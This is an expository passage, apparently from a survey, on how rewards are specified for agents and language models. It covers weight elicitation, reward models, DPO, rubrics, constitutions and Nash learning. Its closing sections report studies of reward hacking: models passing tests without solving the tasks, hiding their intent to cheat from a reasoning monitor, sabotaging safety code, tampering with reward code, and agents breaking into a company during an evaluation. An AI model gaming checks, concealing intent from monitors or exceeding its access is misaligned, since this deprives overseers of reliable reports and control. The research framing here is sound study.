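1. List the objectives and ask why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Then find something measurable for each, such as dollars or seconds.
2. Draw a graph of which measurements cause which, and choose the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if the designer includes it or covers all of its direct causes. An algorithm can find the cheapest set in polynomial time.
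3. Find the weights by asking the person to compare invented trips.

The third step narrows down the person's trade-offs with a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth somewhere between \$0 and \$1.28. The first question is whether the person would pay \$6.40 to arrive ten minutes earlier. A yes means a minute is worth at least 64 cents. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers determine the value to within a cent. With $n$ measurements, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $n$ times the logarithm of the precision required.

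Asking why an objective matters directly guards against rewarding means instead of ends, and comparing complete trips means the person doesn't have to anticipate what happens next. The second step partly undoes the first of these benefits, because it allows a designer to replace an outcome with its causes. For example, if hard braking causes discomfort, the reward could penalise braking instead of discomfort itself, which would be wrong in a vehicle where braking no longer bothers anyone. Each question concerns only weights that are still possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as a strength, but it means that if the person gets the first answer wrong, the procedure discards the true weights and no later answer reveals the mistake. Shi and Knox report no test of the framework, either with people or in simulation.

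Knox and colleagues had earlier suggested expressing every outcome in money, which would make separate weights unnecessary. Governments already do this for some outcomes that are hard to value. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at \$11.6 million. A designer could defend basing the penalty for a fatal crash on that figure, but it doesn't help set the penalty for frightening a passenger.

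These studies offer little basis for comparing rewards with other ways to state an objective. Booth and colleagues suggest that the explicit states of reward machines might guide people to write fewer wrong specifications, but they did not test this. They also did not ask anyone to demonstrate the task or describe it in logic. A demonstration would have been easy, since the agent only has to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. But a learner shown the task in only one layout would still have to work out whether drinking was part of the goal.

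## Observed practice: rewards and their rivals in training language models

Developers of language models also have to turn human judgements into rewards, for tasks from writing poems to repairing software. They mostly use these rewards to train a policy. The trained model then answers questions without using the reward, so it does not directly benefit from the main advantage of having one, the ability to replan.

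### Text generation as a Markov decision process

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action appends one token:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

In the usual settings, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes them, there is no discounting and every reward is zero until the text ends, when the whole answer gets a score. *CPGD* (2025) also describes a simpler version in which the complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a single action, so there is a reward $r(x,y)$ but no transitions.

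Because the state contains the whole text, a reward can depend on anything in it and still be Markov. A rule such as "mention the price exactly once" needs no extra memory, unlike the rule about the care robot's pill. But there are too many states for value iteration, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

The transition dynamics are the same for every prompt and every model, because each new token is added to the end of the text. A reward for plain text is therefore never used with new transition probabilities, but it must still score prompts and answers unlike those in its training data.

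Dynamics can change again when a model uses tools or acts in a live environment, because the result of running a program or searching the web becomes part of the next state. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions remain deterministic if the tool adds no randomness. However, even a deterministic tool can behave differently after an update. In the multi-turn tasks of *ArCHer* (2024), an external environment supplies a reward after each message. Suppose a shopping agent has learned a fixed reward for pressing "buy", and the shop then attaches a subscription to that button. The learned reward is now out of date, like the average reward for stepping onto the bridge, but a reward for the resulting order would still be right.

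### Using a reward in training or at run time

In training, developers usually look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, the Kullback-Leibler term measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model might produce the same few high-scoring answers every time.

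Best-of-$n$ sampling uses the reward at run time instead. The model writes $n$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is the closest common practice to replanning, because the developer can change the reward without retraining the model. But answering each question takes about $n$ times as much computation, and the method can only choose among answers that the model already produces. It also favors answers that the reward model overrates. If one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a top score, the user sees such an answer 0.1% of the time with a single sample and about 9.5% of the time with the best of 100.

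A search can also apply the reward before an answer is complete. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising ones. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that a simple beam search meaningfully improved a model's answers, even though the only reward was implicit in the model's own probabilities.

### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a separate network that gives an answer one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a layer that converts the internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score. They then fit it to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula,

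$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips, applied to whole answers. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the formula predicts that people will prefer that answer 73% of the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most common preference model.

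The main advantage of a reward fitted to human preferences is that it works for anything people can compare. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can choose between them even though no test can determine which is better. The paper also notes that a single number leaves out how preferences drift, sometimes while a person is labelling a long series of examples, and how the way a screen displays the options can influence the choice. The fitted reward mixes these effects with what people want from an answer.

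### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the training objective above and defines

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the objective for a prompt $x$ becomes

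$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The policy does not affect the first term, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. Solving its definition for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. If $y_w$ is the answer that a person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the probability of that choice is

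$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the language model itself to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. For $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them with probabilities of about 36% and 64%. The implicit rewards are then $\log(0.36/0.6) \approx -0.52$ and $\log(0.64/0.4) \approx 0.48$. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z \approx 1.52$, so the difference between them is still 1.

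*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) identifies two ways direct preference optimization (DPO) saves work: it needs no separate reward model, and it trains by ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. In the experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization*, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a learned reward at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. DPO is still in use, and *FestDPO* (2026) applies it to generators that produce their output in a few steps.

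The saving has a cost for reuse. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for each token, the implicit reward of an optimal policy is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. This is the true reward with potential shaping, and it equals the optimal advantage. Shaping does no harm in plain text because the next state is always the old text plus the token. In a live environment, a log ratio for the action alone would have to average over possible next states, and it could mislead a planner in the way the dry-weather advantages did on the icy river. A developer also cannot edit the reward separately, since the reward and the policy are the same network.

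### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit rewards trained from the same language models on the same data. They used six models with between one and eight billion parameters and measured how often each kind of reward ranked two answers correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

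| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | the same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | new comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

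An implicit reward can learn to recognise good answers even when its language model does not learn to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, although its language model never produced a correct route. This is evidence against the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the same network has to learn both tasks.

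This is possible because the implicit reward can put correct answers ahead by a margin $\delta$ without their total probability growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta = \beta$ and that probability starts at one in a trillion, a rise to less than three in a trillion is enough, and the model will still practically never write a correct answer.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording instead. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making "yes" more likely at some point in the text can make "certainly" less likely there, so raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

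In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer four phrases that express agreement over four that express disagreement, then replaced all eight with paraphrases. The explicit rewards still preferred agreement every time, but the implicit ones did so only about 2% of the time.

The paper's results are less negative than its title suggests. After training on chat, the implicit rewards were ten percentage points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Neither kind of reward transfers reliably, as the last row of the table shows. The results also come from small models, and they measure how well a reward ranks answers, not how good a policy is after training on it.

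### Programs that check answers

For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward. It compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code on tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) models text generation with a binary reward of this kind.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that training with rule-based rewards raised a language model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the model, did not use a neural reward model at this stage because the language model might have learned to exploit it during large-scale training.

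A programmed check takes little compute per answer, and a developer can read exactly what it rewards. But it covers only what somebody managed to program. A correct number earns full reward even if the argument for it is wrong, and code can pass every test but be unreadable or fail on untested inputs. Rewarding individual steps reduces this problem in mathematics, but then something has to judge each step.

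### Rubrics and constitutions

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer with a weight for each, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that gives the advice in plain language but doesn't ask about medication earns 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. An answer that omits only the emergency advice still earns 0.5. The weighted sum lets good style partly offset a dangerous omission, unless the designer makes the advice a condition for any reward.

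In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models on rubric scores. On a benchmark of health questions, their best method improved results by up to about 30% relative to training on a single overall rating from a model. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to subjects without one right answer, but experts or models have to write them, and a judge has to evaluate every answer.

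A constitution states general principles rather than criteria for a single question. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked a language model which of two answers better followed a principle, then trained a reward model on its choices. This converts the written principles into comparisons, and then into a numerical reward. Anyone can read the principles, but finding out how the model judging the answers interprets them requires experiments.

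Constitutions can also guide a model's outputs at run time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for answers by 23.7%. The classifiers block text and are not used to train the model, so developers can update them separately when the rules change.

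### Preferences that run in circles

A reward puts all answers on one scale, but the preferences of a group can run in circles even if every member is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a case with three people and three answers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Suppose two out of three people prefer answer A to answer B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward.

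The fitted reward also depends on which answers people compared. If most of the data compares A with B, A gets a higher reward than B. Adding many comparisons with C lowers A's reward and raises B's, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues prove that a fitted reward always depends on the mix of comparisons when the formula cannot represent the preferences exactly. A reward learned from one model's answers may therefore be wrong for the next model, even in an environment with the same dynamics.

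They propose learning a preference model that takes two answers as input and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The goal is then a policy that no other policy can beat:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to produce the preferred answer. In the example above, it gives each answer a third of the time. During training, the model plays against a mixture of its current and initial versions. The reward is still a number, the probability of winning, but it changes with the opponent for a given answer.

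Suppose the three people stand for groups that make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. A reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison is highest for B, so a model that simply maximises it always answers B. Yet 66% of people prefer A to B. The Nash policy answers A 36% of the time, and B and C 32% of the time each. Munos and colleagues think a mixture like this is more faithful to the population's diversity.

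The penalty for diverging from the reference model reduces this contrast in practice. The best and worst fitted rewards differ by only about 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the reward-trained model would answer B only about 43% of the time. The two methods differ sharply only if the penalty is weak or the comparisons are very lopsided.

Maximising reward can differ from winning comparisons even when people's preferences are not circular. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have rewards of 0, $\log 2$ and $\log 9$, which fit people's preferences perfectly. A model that gives the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time has an average reward of 0.73. A model that always gives the middle answer has a lower average reward, 0.69, but people prefer its answer to the first model's 50.5%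 of the time.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text. Google's PaLM 2, used as the judge, rated the best Nash-trained model's summaries above those of a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. The researchers warn that this does not establish which approach is better, because the two relied on different learned models of preference and the experiment was small. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports competitive results when training language models with a later variant, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models.

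Developers choose among these representations partly by what they can afford and what they need to inspect:

| Representation | Main cost | Scope | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | comparisons, a second network and reinforcement learning | anything people can compare | scores for any answer, without reasons |
| DPO | comparisons and one supervised training run | anything people can compare | implicit scores, tied to one policy |
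| Program | writing tests or collecting solutions | tasks with a checkable result | the complete rule |
| Rubric or constitution | writing the text and running a judge on many answers | most tasks that people can describe | the text, but not how the judge will read it |
| Direct comparisons | comparisons and training against a changing opponent | anything people can compare, including circular preferences | win rates against particular opponents |

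### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how rewards shape an agent's motives, gives the example of code that replaces its own tests with ones that always succeed. The essay also notes that many people have recently started using the term for any model that cheats on a task, even after training, when there is no reward to earn.

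*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to pass coding tests without solving the problems. A second model that read its written reasoning caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and continued cheating.

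METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in finished models. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on a set of research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, and in 0.7% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. When asked afterwards whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 said it did not, so a failure to understand the task is unlikely to explain the cheating. METR selected the tasks, so these percentages do not measure how often the model cheats in everyday use.

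For Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents' main motivation seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

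### Do trained models pursue reward?

These incidents make it tempting to describe a trained model as an agent that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this description is usually wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

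where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The reward only scales the update. A high reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the answer, and none of them has to represent the reward. A model that earned rewards for correct sums might have learned to value correctness, to value the user's approval, or to follow rules of arithmetic without anything we would call a goal.

The argument applies to the usual practice with language models, where the reward is absent once training ends. It does not apply to planners like value iteration, which read the reward function and search for the behaviour that maximises it, or to best-of-$n$ sampling, which selects outputs by reward.

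One reply to Turner is that training selects for reward-seeking even if nobody intends it. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that human raters make mistakes, and that when they do, a model that aims for high ratings will score better than one that aims to be honest. Enough training should therefore select for the first kind of model.

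This reply depends on how often the two aims lead to different answers during training. If they never do, the update favours neither, just as nobody could infer the penalty for falling from crossings in dry weather. If they often do and the reward favours the wrong one, Cotra's argument becomes much stronger. Her argument also requires the model to try reward-seeking behaviour, since training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs.

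*Reward Function Design* takes an intermediate position. It considers agents that judge their plans by a learned value function, which training gradually shapes to approximate the reward. The two can differ in unfamiliar situations, and the agent then acts on the value function and may even work against its own reward function. For example, many people refuse an addictive drug that they would find rewarding, and some people with an addiction take medicine that removes the drug's reward.

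The essay also warns of the opposite failure, in which the agent's motives may come to fit the reward too closely as training continues, including its errors. An agent that depends on human feedback could learn to coerce people into giving good ratings. Stopping the updates earlier would limit this, but the agent's motives would then depend more on the order of its experiences and on how it extends familiar concepts to new cases.

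A related problem is that most rewards depend only on visible behaviour, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for being caught lying. The essay argues that an agent will learn to avoid being caught. The OpenAI model that learned to hide its intentions fits this prediction. However, the essay is mainly about a future kind of AI that works like the human brain, and it extends the argument to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

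Experiments give each side some support. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on tasks where it could cheat, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. So cheating on other tasks can generalise to tampering with the reward, as Cotra's argument would suggest, but the tampering was so rare that it is hard to reconcile with a strong general desire for reward.

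MacDiarmid and colleagues' later study offers more direct evidence for Turner's view. In one version, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved 75% to 90% less on other tests than it did without that instruction. The reward function was the same in both versions, so it cannot by itself have determined what the model learned to pursue.

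A developer can inspect a reward model and reuse it to train another language model, but has no guarantee that either language model has learned the objective the reward model represents. Correcting a number in the reward does not change a trained model until someone retrains it, and the developer then has to test what it learned.
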